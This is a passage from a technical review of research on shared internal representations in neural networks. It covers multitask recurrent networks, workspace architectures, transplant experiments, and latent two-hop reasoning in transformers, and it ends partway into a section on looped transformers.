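A *recurrent* network feeds its activity back into itself at every time step, which lets it hold information over time. Earlier work had found that in a recurrent network trained on 20 related tasks, silencing one cluster of units harmed only the tasks that shared a particular computation. To find out why, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 similar tasks, most of them standard tests from animal research. In one task, the network receives a direction, waits, and then responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. An extra input specifies which task to perform.

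Driscoll and colleagues looked for states where the network's activity would settle if its inputs stayed constant. In tasks that require the network to remember a direction, these states form a ring, where each point stands for one direction. To test whether two tasks used the same ring, they gradually changed the task input from one task's value to the other's and tracked the states. If the ring moved smoothly without breaking up, they counted it as shared. They called such reusable patterns *dynamical motifs*.

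Tasks that required memory for a direction shared a ring. Two tasks that required memory only for a category shared a pair of states, one per category. Some tasks had their own motifs, including one that required an immediate response in the opposite direction and two that required comparing stimuli for a match. The method is better at finding sharing than at ruling it out, because two motifs that seem separate along one path between the task inputs might join along another.

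Lesions supported the same conclusion. When the researchers silenced the units that turn a remembered direction into a delayed response, performance fell only in tasks with a delayed response. Trained networks with different designs also divided the tasks in similar ways, and resembled each other more than untrained networks. The division therefore came from learning the tasks, not just from the design.

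The researchers then tested whether networks could use these parts in a new combination. They trained networks on some tasks, froze all the existing weights, and then gave the networks a new task that requires a response in the opposite direction after a delay. Only the new task's input could change. Networks that had practised opposite responses in one task and delayed responses in another learned the new task about as well as networks that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks with no practice in opposite responses, or no earlier training at all, learned much more slowly or failed.

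Driscoll and colleagues thought a small network might share parts because it lacked room for separate ones. They trained networks nearly ten times larger, with no noise in the inputs or units, and these also shared motifs, so scarce capacity can't have been the main reason. They suggest that the networks reflected the common subtasks in the training set, and that gradient descent may have contributed. The second suggestion fits the analysis by Saxe and colleagues, in which shared pathways dominate because they get more training, regardless of the network's capacity.

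More recent experiments have found a similar mixture of sharing and separation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of economic decision. Four of the tasks used largely the same directions in the networks' activity, although the task with three options needed an extra dimension. The fifth task, which presented its options one after another and so depended on working memory, used a nearly separate set of directions.

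Looking at single units makes it easy to misjudge how much a network shares between tasks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that have no computation in common. When units could take only positive values, 74% of them specialised in one of the two tasks. When units ranged from −1 to 1, only 30% did, and silencing units could not disrupt one task while sparing the other.

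Saha and colleagues then found and removed directions in the activity instead, each of which could involve many units. An index of how selectively they could disrupt each task rose from 0.00 to 0.37 when they allowed any rotation of the activity, and to 0.47 with a more flexible transformation. The tasks had largely separate mechanisms, although they used the same units. So a unit in a language model that responds to many kinds of text is only weak evidence for a shared format, and a test for one has to look at patterns across units.

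### How many tasks an abstract code needs

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) measured how many tasks a network must learn before it develops a general code. Five variables described each stimulus, much as colour and shape might describe a berry. The researchers mixed these variables so that each input unit responded only to particular combinations of them. They then trained feedforward networks to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a weighted sum of the five variables was positive.

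Johnston and Fusi call a representation *abstract* if a classifier trained on it with stimuli from one part of the range also works on the rest. For example, if a network represents colour in the same way for every shape, a rule that separates red from blue round berries will also separate red from blue long ones. To test for this, they trained a simple classifier to answer a new question using stimuli from one half of the range, then tried it on the other half. The classifier's input was the network's last layer before the outputs.

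A network trained on one task kept little beyond the answer to that task. When the network was trained on 8 tasks, the classifier's accuracy on the untrained half passed 90%. On a stricter test, in which a simple decoder had to recover the variables' actual values, results were similarly high with 9 tasks. When each task applied to only part of the range, as a ripeness test might apply to only one kind of fruit, the network needed 14 tasks to do as well on both tests.

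A simplified version of the network helps to explain these numbers. For a stimulus x, its loss is

L(x) = ½ Σᵢ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]ᵢ²

A contains the weights that define the tasks, sign(Ax) gives the correct answers, r(x) is the activity of the last layer, and W turns that activity into outputs. The sum runs over the P tasks. Johnston and Fusi showed that the correct answers vary along roughly min(P, D) directions, where D is the number of underlying variables. With two tasks and five variables, the network needs only two directions and can discard the rest. With 100 tasks, it needs about five, because every answer depends on the same five variables. Gradient descent strengthens those directions because they reduce the error on many tasks at once.

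The design of the network could have produced this result, because every output had to read from the same layer. To check, Johnston and Fusi kept the design and changed the questions. They divided the range of stimuli into cells and assigned "yes" or "no" to each cell at random, so the questions had no common structure. Networks trained only on these questions did not form a strongly abstract code. The code still formed when the researchers mixed 15 of the original questions with 45 random ones. It also formed when every layer was as wide as the input, so a narrow layer wasn't responsible.

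This is the clearest evidence among the small-network experiments that training demands can cause a shared format, because the researchers varied the number and structure of the tasks while holding the design fixed, and the representations changed accordingly. The result also fits the argument from reuse, in which many operations need the same few facts. But Johnston and Fusi later found, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, that context-dependent tasks can lead to separate representations. Almost everything a language model does depends on context, so we can't judge from the 2023 result alone how much sharing to expect in one.

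### Shared codes without a workspace

A code can serve many tasks without being available to many processes at the same time. Driscoll's networks performed one task per trial, and the remembered direction went to only three output units. The networks reused the same ring across tasks, but it didn't have to supply a dozen different operations during one trial. Johnston and Fusi's networks come closer to broadcast, because up to 60 outputs read from one layer, but each output did very little processing and none combined what it read with information from elsewhere.

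The experiments also cover the three proposed demands unevenly. They test reuse directly, but they test chaining mostly as memory for a sequence, which is simpler than looking up one fact and using it to look up another. No task required a network to report on its own processing, so the experiments provide no evidence about that demand.

The tasks also didn't require a network to choose only a few results to share. The last layer of Johnston and Fusi's network could hold all five variables at once, and every output could read all of them. The animats had very few units, but this made the units work together more closely and didn't create a separate store that only some results could enter.

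## Experiments on networks built with a shared channel

None of the networks in those experiments had a component reserved for sharing results. Other researchers have built such a channel into a network and then trained the network on tasks where sharing might help. These experiments can show whether training makes a network use the channel and what kind of message it learns to send, but they can't show that training would create a channel in a network without one.

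### Workspaces built to improve performance

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) takes networks whose modules normally exchange information in pairs and has them communicate through a small shared memory instead. The memory has a few slots, each holding a vector. At every step, the modules compete to write to the slots through an attention mechanism that compares each slot's contents with each module's output. In one version, only the best-matching modules can write. All the modules then read the updated slots.

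The workspace's gains varied between experiments. When a transformer had to track an object in a video while other objects sometimes covered it, the workspace raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 71.3%, a difference about as large as the variation the paper reports. The benefit was clearer when a modular network learned one Atari game and then another. The workspace raised its scores by a median of 13% on the first game and 11% on the second.

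Bengio, who had argued in 2017 for a small shared state, co-wrote the paper, and one of its experiments supports that idea. The network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls, and the researchers scored how cleanly it kept different balls in different modules, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.28 without a workspace and 0.92 with a workspace of five slots. With two slots it scored only 0.15, and with ten it scored 0.35, so a shared channel can be too narrow or too wide.

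Goyal and colleagues argue that a single channel makes modules adopt a common language. They measured performance and how the modules divided the work, but did not examine the messages.

In a later experiment on chaining operations, *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025) built a network to add two numbers and give the last digit of the sum. It has an input module, a module that adds one, and an output module, all connected only through a workspace. A small recurrent network, the router, receives the number to be added and selects which module to use at each step. To add 3 to 2, it has to select the input module to write 2, then the adding module three times, then the output module.

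The trained router did this correctly for every combination of numbers. When the input was a picture of a handwritten digit, accuracy was 90%. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also left some numbers out of training and compared their network with a small transformer and a standard recurrent network. Their network did better on the left-out numbers in all but one condition. The internal states of the other two networks hardly changed from step to step, which suggests that those networks had learned the answers directly instead of counting up to them.

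However, the common format was in place before the router learned anything. In the simpler version, the researchers specified it by hand. In the version with handwritten digits, they first trained the workspace to represent a picture of a 7 and the label "7" in the same way, then froze that part of the network. The experiment is evidence that chaining through a shared format helps a network handle new cases, but it did not test whether the need to chain would produce the format.

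Researchers have since tried the idea in language models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes how another group improved the reasoning of pretrained models by adding an explicit workspace. However, researchers can't infer how a network uses its channel from higher scores or from its wiring. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that fairly separate modules can have almost no division of labour between them.

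### The football example

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, developed a way to find out what a network does with its channel. Suppose one module stores who holds each object, and another stores where the people are. The network answers "Where is the football?" correctly until the researchers cut the connection between the modules.

Two different computations could explain these facts. In *recombination*, the first module sends the name of the person who has the football, and the second combines it with its own information to look up that person's location. In *relay*, the first module obtains the location some other way and sends it to the second, which passes it on as the answer. Both networks would be equally accurate, and cutting the channel would disable both.

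He and Wu separate them with a transplant. In the original text, Jeff is holding the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor text, Bill is holding it in the kitchen. The researchers run the network on the donor text, record the first module's message, and insert it while the network processes the original text.

If the network ignores the message, it should still answer "room". If the message contains a finished answer that the receiver relays, the network should answer "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the receiver looks him up in its own records, the network should answer "hospital". This *hybrid answer* is wrong for both texts, so the network is unlikely to give it unless it combines information from the two.

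The choice of donor determines whether the experiment can distinguish a relayed answer from a recombined one. Researchers often use a donor that differs from the original in only one fact, such as who has the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both texts, and the two answers would be the same.

To check the method, He and Wu trained four small networks whose designs forced them to either relay or recombine. The transplant identified the correct computation in all 4,096 cases.

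### A language model that recombines

He and Wu's main model, AFGW, has 6.9 million weights and answers questions about invented worlds with four people, four objects and four places. It has four modules. One can read only the records of who holds what, another can read only the records of where people are, and the other two can't read any. The model goes through four rounds of processing for each token it produces. In each round r, every module e writes a message p, called a packet, and the packets compete for a share π of the broadcast b:

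bʳ⁺¹ = Σₑ πₑʳ pₑʳ

The shares, including one for an empty packet, add up to 1. Every module receives the same mixture. In the next round, the two fact-reading modules use it to form *queries*, the vectors that determine which record each looks up.

The final stage, which chooses the words of the answer, cannot read the broadcast. It depends on the module responsible for the question, called the receiver. For "Where is the football?", the receiver is the module that tracks where people are, and the source is the module that tracks who has the football. He and Wu trained the model only on correct answers and never specified what a packet should contain.

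When tested in worlds held back from training, four models trained in this way correctly answered 98% of the questions that required both kinds of record. Setting the broadcast to zero reduced their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, and on questions that needed only one record by at most 2.3 points.

Some loss was inevitable, since the broadcast is the only connection between the modules. But an ideal guesser that saw only the receiver's records would get 46–53% of the answers right, while the models got 21–27%. He and Wu conclude that training determines how heavily a model depends on its channel. Disruption may explain part of the gap, because the models were never trained on these questions with an empty broadcast.

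He and Wu next transplanted a single packet, the last one from the source that could still affect the first word of the answer. With the transplant, the models gave the hybrid answer in 97% of 2,048 cases and the donor's answer in 1%. Without it, they gave the hybrid answer in 0.4%.

The packet could have worked by changing the receiver's query, or by changing its internal state more directly. To test this, He and Wu first left the transplanted packet in place but restored the receiver's original queries, and the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original broadcast and inserted only the queries that the transplant had produced, which gave the same output as the full transplant, again in 2,047 cases. The changed query was therefore both necessary and sufficient. Random changes of the same size left most of the transplant's effect in place.

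The queries also identified a particular person. He and Wu took queries from a donor text in which a third person, Cara, had the football. When they inserted these queries, the models gave Cara's location from the original text in 572 of 586 cases.

### One message for several receivers

Because a broadcast must reach several receivers, He and Wu trained two further models with one source and three receivers. One receiver held people's locations, another their colours and the third their access rights. If the source's packet changed from Jeff to Bill, each receiver should look up its own kind of fact about Bill.

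After a single packet was transplanted, all three receivers gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 cases, compared with 3% without the transplant. They never all copied the donor's answers. Most of the remaining failures were probably ordinary mistakes, because the models got all three answers right in only 85% of cases without intervention. This is the paper's best evidence for a shared representation rather than a useful message, because changing one pattern altered three different uses of it.

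Recombination alone doesn't establish sharing. In another variant, modules sent packets directly to one another without a workspace, and the transplant still produced the hybrid answer in 79% of cases. Recombination didn't require competition for the broadcast either. When the researchers fixed every module's share of the broadcast at one fifth, the models recombined just as often, provided the transplant included the packets from the three rounds that could affect the answer.

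The design also supplied much of the common format. Of the 640 numbers in a packet, 512 hold mixtures of word vectors from the records the module has just read, and all the modules use the same vocabulary. Transplanting only these 512 numbers produced the hybrid answer in 1,741 of 2,048 cases, whereas transplanting the other 128 did so in 41. The models had to learn which word to send and how to use it, but not how to encode it.

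### How training data changed the message

In the main models, the source could not have sent a finished answer, because it couldn't read the location records. In four other models, He and Wu let the source read both sets of records. In another four, they let the receiver read both, so it could have worked out the whole answer alone. All eight models still recombined, giving the hybrid answer in 97% of cases. The four whose receivers could read both sets lost about 75 points when the channel was off.

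Normal training begins with a stage of single-fact questions, which might have pushed the models towards recombination. To test this, He and Wu trained eight more models from random weights, with two-fact questions from the start, and these recombined too.

The analysis by Saxe and colleagues suggests a reason. In the main training stage, half of each batch consists of single-fact questions, so the receiver gets plenty of practice looking up a person's location. A source that sends a name can rely on the receiver for this second lookup, but one that sends a location has to learn it itself. He and Wu did not test this explanation.

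They did get the same architecture to relay information from the source to the receiver. They trained two models with the same starting weights on the same questions in the same order. In both models, the source could read all the records. In one of them, whenever a training question required both kinds of record, they scrambled the receiver's records of the facts needed for the answer, so that only the source could find the answer.

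Both models answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly when all the records were intact, and both failed without the channel. A transplant from an ordinary donor changed both models' answers to the donor's in every case. With a donor that made the three possible answers different, the model trained on scrambled records gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other model gave the hybrid answer in all 512.

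Scrambling the receiver's records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to produce mostly relay. He and Wu trained four models this way, and each gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. Training favoured sending the finished answer because that works on every example, while sending a name works only when the receiver's records are intact.

This is a problem for any simple link between task demands and a shared working representation. The two networks answered the same questions with the same accuracy, but one passed on an intermediate fact and the other passed on a conclusion. The intermediate fact, the name "Bill", could help other parts of a network find Bill's location, colour or access rights, while the conclusion, "kitchen", answers one question and is of little further use.

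### When a network can do without the channel

He and Wu also trained a different workspace model, in which one module reads every record and the output stage can read the workspace directly. Its task was to follow short stories in which people move between places and pick up objects. Two models of this design answered all 8,192 test questions correctly.

The modules made no use of the broadcast. Setting it to zero changed none of the answers, and neither did replacing it in every round with a broadcast from another question. The module that read the records carried out both lookups in its own internal state. The output stage did read the workspace directly, and cutting that connection caused 405 errors in 2,048 cases. So the network had specialised parts, competition and a broadcast, but it didn't use the broadcast to combine information.

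The table compares the versions. "Separate records" refers to the four main models.

| Version | Models | Correct with broadcast | Correct without it | After the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records | 4 | 98% | 24% | Hybrid answer in 97% |
| Receiver reads everything | 4 | 98% | 22% | Hybrid answer in 97% |
| Source reads everything | 4 | 98% | 25% | Hybrid answer in 97% |
| Source reads everything, all relevant examples scrambled | 1 | 99.8% | 9% | Donor's answer in 99.8% |
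| Source reads everything, a quarter scrambled | 4 | 97% | 16% | Donor's answer in 95% |
| One module reads everything | 2 | 100% | 100% | No change |

In the designs in the second and last rows, one module could have answered alone. In the last design, no other module had any facts to contribute, whereas in the second, the source still read records and had been trained to do so. This difference may explain the apparent contradiction between their results, but the designs also had different tasks and output stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

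Another experiment added a direct connection between the two fact-reading modules. When this connection started at zero and could develop during training, the models hardly used it. He and Wu then trained two models with the workspace switched off in half of the examples, and these learned to use both routes. With the workspace set to zero, they lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512. A transplant through the workspace still moved 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size, so ablation alone would have understated how much the workspace mattered.

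Larger models can also make little use of a channel. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) studied four vision-language models that produce a series of internal vectors, called latent tokens, before answering a question about an image. These vectors are meant to serve as intermediate visual steps. The researchers replaced them with zeros, noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or left them out. For every model and benchmark, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal.

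Viveiros and colleagues traced this to the training data. The latent tokens mostly encoded a part of the image that the model could already see, so it gained little by reading them. When they trained one of the models on images with that part hidden, it did learn to read the tokens. Its accuracy was 75% with the correct tokens and about 60% with uninformative ones.

The retrained model learned to read the channel without learning to write to it well. In a task about rotating shapes, it scored 86% when the researchers supplied the correct latent tokens, but only 33% when it had to produce its own, compared with 25% for random guessing.

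Shortcuts in the training data can have a similar effect. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examines a language model that can reason in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers trained it on multi-step questions, but added clues that let it guess the correct answers without working through the steps. It scored nearly 100% when the clues pointed to the right answer and 13% when they were absent. A similar model trained without the clues scored slightly above 60%. Giving a network a channel suited to step-by-step reasoning doesn't make it reason that way if the training data contain a shortcut.

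### Models in which nobody built a channel

An ordinary language model has no barrier separating its modules and no single message to intercept. The transplant method can still work if researchers can identify which part of the model's activity carries the information, find where the model uses it, and construct cases with three different possible answers.

He and Wu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained transformer with about 1.5 billion weights. The model first answered a question about who owned something. It was then given a table of names and locker codes and had to give the code for the person it had just named. He and Wu replaced the internal vector for that name with one from a donor conversation. The number of hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128, while the donor's own answer appeared in only 11 cases.

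The change worked through attention, which determined which row of the table the model read. The researchers repeated their two query tests on the attention weights, and both succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed. Random changes of the same size succeeded in two cases. Ablation gave a weaker result, as it had in the model with two routes. The model still answered 69 questions correctly, down from 100, when the researchers replaced the name's contribution to attention with an average.

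This shows that a pretrained model can recombine, but the message was a name the model had already written out in text, not a hidden intermediate result like "spider" in the sentence about webs. The experiment also had only one reader, so it doesn't test whether the format is shared.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, had already found recombination inside a single pass through a model, and He and Wu's method builds on theirs. Variengien and Winsor studied 18 pretrained language models with 125 million to 70 billion weights. Each task asked for a particular item from a text, such as the city in a story. They took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that asked for the city and inserted it into a prompt that told a story about Bob in Paris but asked for something else. The model then applied the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story and answered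 "Paris".

In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the transplant gave the hybrid answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gave to a correct answer. In one model with 2.8 billion weights, the transplant made no difference before layer 13, produced the hybrid answer around layers 15 and 16, and produced the donor's answer after layer 27. So the same vector seems to carry a question halfway through the model and an answer near the end.

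The transplant also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector represented more than the wording or layout. Variengien and Winsor found that different attention heads retrieved the answer in different cases, and some contributed only if the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. This is consistent with a common message that many components can use, but they did not test whether all these heads read the same pattern. They studied models that were already trained, so they couldn't determine which training demands produced this arrangement.

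He and Wu's tests therefore apply to ordinary transformers better than their findings about training do. They separated their modules' knowledge by design, while an ordinary transformer has a mixture of separate and common knowledge. All its attention heads can access facts in the prompt, at least in the form that earlier layers have given them. But layer 30 can use a fact stored in the weights of layer 10 only if an earlier layer has written it to the residual stream or layer 30 stores its own copy. If He and Wu's results apply to ordinary transformers, the pressure to pass on intermediate results should be strongest for facts stored in this way, so experiments that train ordinary transformers to combine stored facts test this more directly. Experiments that swap concepts inside Claude apply the same logic to a model with many components that could read a concept.

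## Experiments on two-step reasoning in transformers

"The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is a two-hop question. The answer, Yoko Ono, depends on John Lennon, whom the question never names. A transformer could find Lennon first and then look up his spouse, or it could store a direct link from the whole phrase to Yoko Ono, which would leave it no intermediate result to reuse. Several groups have tested whether having to chain two facts is enough to make an ordinary transformer learn the two-step method.

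### The layer-order obstacle

Suppose a 32-layer model stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and Lennon's spouse in layer 10. As the model processes the question, "Lennon" appears in the residual stream only after layer 20, too late for layer 10 to use it. Such a model could answer each one-hop question correctly and still fail on the two-hop question.

Swapping the two locations would let the model answer this question but make it fail on others. The model needs the fact about Lennon's marriage second here, but first when completing "The birthplace of the spouse of John Lennon is". A model that can combine any two facts therefore needs an early and a late copy of most of them. This scheme best fitted the measurements of Johnston and colleagues. The second copy takes up weights, and training adds it only if it lowers the loss.

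A model avoids the obstacle by writing out its reasoning (*chain of thought*, or CoT). After it writes "John Lennon", it processes the name as new input, starting again from the first layer. Researchers studying hidden intermediates therefore make the model answer immediately.

### Training long past memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers from random weights on invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts for each. The training data included all 40,000 of these single facts, plus a random sample of the two-hop facts that follow from 95% of them. The researchers then tested the networks on two-hop facts left out of training.

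In one run, the training set contained about seven times as many two-hop facts as single facts. After 14,000 steps, the network answered over 99% of the training set correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new combinations rose to almost 100%. Such delayed improvement is called *grokking*.

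To see what had changed, the researchers converted internal vectors into scores for each word, which show what a vector would make the network output. They also replaced single vectors with ones from slightly different questions and recorded how often the answer changed. In the fully trained network, the layers up to layer 5 looked up the first fact and wrote the intermediate entity to the residual stream. Later layers used that entity to look up the second fact.

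The intermediate entity could already be decoded from the vector at layer 5 when the network had only just memorised its training data. Replacing that vector had very little effect on the answer at first, but the effect grew as the network learned to handle new combinations. For a time, the network held a correct intermediate result that it hardly used. A researcher who only decoded the vector would have wrongly concluded that the network was reasoning in two steps.

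Wang and colleagues attribute the change to how much each method has to store. Memorising everything in that run took roughly 310,000 associations, while the two-step method needs at most 80,000, even with two copies of every fact. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, favours the method that stores less, and stronger weight decay made the change happen sooner.

The ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in the training data mattered even more. When the researchers raised it to 18, the network scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training set. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect. The researchers examined the internal mechanism at only one ratio, but the experiment is still good causal evidence that training on varied combinations makes a transformer more likely to form a reusable intermediate representation.

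### Facts that training never combined

The other 5% of the single facts appeared in training only on their own. When Wang and colleagues tested the network on two-hop questions about these facts, it scored zero, even after 2 million training steps. Layer 5 contained the right intermediate entity and the right second relation, but the later layers had no copy of the second fact because no training question had used it as the second hop.

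The same type of network did not have this trouble with comparisons, such as whether one person is older than another. It could look up both ages at the same time in its early layers and compare them in later layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. After long training, it could also compare entities that it had seen only in individual facts, not in comparisons. The network therefore had difficulty with looking up facts in sequence, not with combining facts in general.

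Wang and colleagues then made the first four layers share weights with the last four, so that any fact stored in the early layers was also available in the later ones. These networks did learn to combine facts that had not been used in any combination during training, although much more slowly than they learned new combinations of facts that had.

### Intermediates in pretrained models

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same two stages in six openly available language models, ranging from about 7 to 70 billion weights. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from a public database. To rule out shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer".

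"Hopping Too Late" tested language models on two-step prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate entity is John Lennon. The model's internal vector at the word "Imagine" was inserted into another prompt, which led the model to describe whatever the vector represented. Across the models, this revealed the intermediate entity for 41% to 78% of the questions. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the entity first became readable around layer 9, on average, when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it knew both facts but failed to combine them.

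If a model sometimes computes the intermediate answer too late, moving it to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues recorded a vector from a later layer, ran the question again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This could produce the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had failed despite knowing both facts. They tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair worked, which raises these percentages. But the result does suggest that early layers can often use vectors from later layers, so the two must share at least part of a format.

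Models also combine facts much more reliably when some kinds of intermediate link them than when others do. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models still succeeded 80% of the time when the intermediate was a country, but only 5% when it was a year, as in a question about who hosted the Olympics in the year an actor was born. Perhaps countries serve as a step towards other facts far more often than years do in ordinary text, which would fit the argument from reuse.

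### Teaching a trained model new facts

Researchers can't fully check which combinations of facts a commercial model saw in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching existing models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, facts about invented people. A model might learn that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 such pairs, training also included the two-hop question that combines both facts, to show the models what to do. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts.

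The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer the 243 new two-hop questions immediately, they did no better than chance. The results of Wang and colleagues would predict this, because training had never combined the facts behind those questions with any others. Even the 450 demonstrated pairs included only one two-hop fact for every two single facts.

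Layer order can't be the whole explanation. If the models had stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would have been in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first fact of each pair only in the early layers and the second only in later ones, but the model still failed. They also tried adding a training term that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person partway through. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

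Balesni and colleagues speculate that the two facts are learned in mismatched formats. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training shapes an internal vector that makes it output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, training shapes how it processes "Hay" as input. Neither task requires the vector that produces "Hay" to resemble the one computed from "Hay" as input. If this is right, the model had learned both facts but had no shared working representation of Hay to connect them.

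A 2025 revision of the paper added an experiment with more encouraging results. Llama 3 8B learned facts that linked invented people to real things, such as a woman whose favourite programming language is Scala. It then had to answer two-hop questions that combined these facts with real ones, such as when the woman's favourite language was released. Across 17 sets of facts, it learned more than 99% of the new facts and had already learned about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately, just under a third of what it could have answered by combining the facts it had learned. It can't have memorised these answers, because the people were invented for the experiment.

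Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference. Perhaps Scala appeared in many contexts in the original training text, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, so the model had already learned to connect the two forms. "Hay" appeared in only a couple of facts. The models also did better than chance when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

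### Capable networks can stay fragmented

A network may perform well without a general method. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. For example, one neuron in layer 30 of one model most strongly promotes the outputs "5", "005" and "05", and they classified it partly as a detector of results between 4 and 6. Many such rules together can produce the right sum without any part of the network carrying out the whole addition.

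This is stronger evidence against a general procedure than against a shared format. Hundreds of narrow rules could read the numbers from the same internal code and contribute to the same output. A model can also have both kinds of solution at once. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, who found true two-hop reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside shortcuts that go straight to the answer.

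Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, question the common belief that internal representations improve as models get larger. They hypothesise that gradient descent tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A fractured representation splits up information that belongs together, leaving the network with several redundant versions of it. The fragments become entangled with unrelated ones, so behaviours that should be independent affect each other. The networks of Wang and colleagues show a mild form of fracture, since they kept two separately learned copies of the same fact, and correcting one copy would leave the other unchanged.

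High accuracy can't refute the hypothesis. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which builds on it, points out that two networks can give the same outputs on ordinary inputs and still respond differently when researchers intervene on their internal states. The multitask experiments of Driscoll and colleagues and of Johnston and Fusi are better evidence against a universal version of the hypothesis. Those networks also learned by gradient descent, but they developed shared internal codes when their tasks had enough in common. Fracture is therefore a risk, but it depends on what the network has to learn.

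### How far current models get

Models have become much better since 2024 at reasoning without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, January 2026) tested them on chains of real but unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%.

GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini doesn't let users switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores at a little under 10%.

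The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute but does not lengthen the chain of layers, because each position can read only what earlier positions produced in lower layers. It may help by letting the model attempt the same lookup in several places. Models also did better when they had to add up several facts than when they had to look up the same number of facts in sequence. Similarly, the comparison task was easier for the networks of Wang and colleagues.

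Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested models on more than factual questions. They used 43 benchmarks to estimate the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

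OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts its time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same benchmarks, with especially large gains on tasks that require sequential steps. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly reached the maximum score.

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts. One set asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the prompt identifies the city less directly than the last.

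| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops and Sol two or three. The test was small and informal, but Astra's accuracy falls steadily as the chain grows, as we would expect if it works through the steps. It is hard to believe that a model would store such odd combinations directly.

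### Looped transformers

A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer runs the same layers several times, feeding the output back in each time. This removes the layer-order obstacle, because a single stored copy of a fact is available on every pass. Looping should also favour a common format, because the weights that process the name "John Lennon" from the input on the first pass must process the model's own internal result on the next. This is easier if the two have similar representations.

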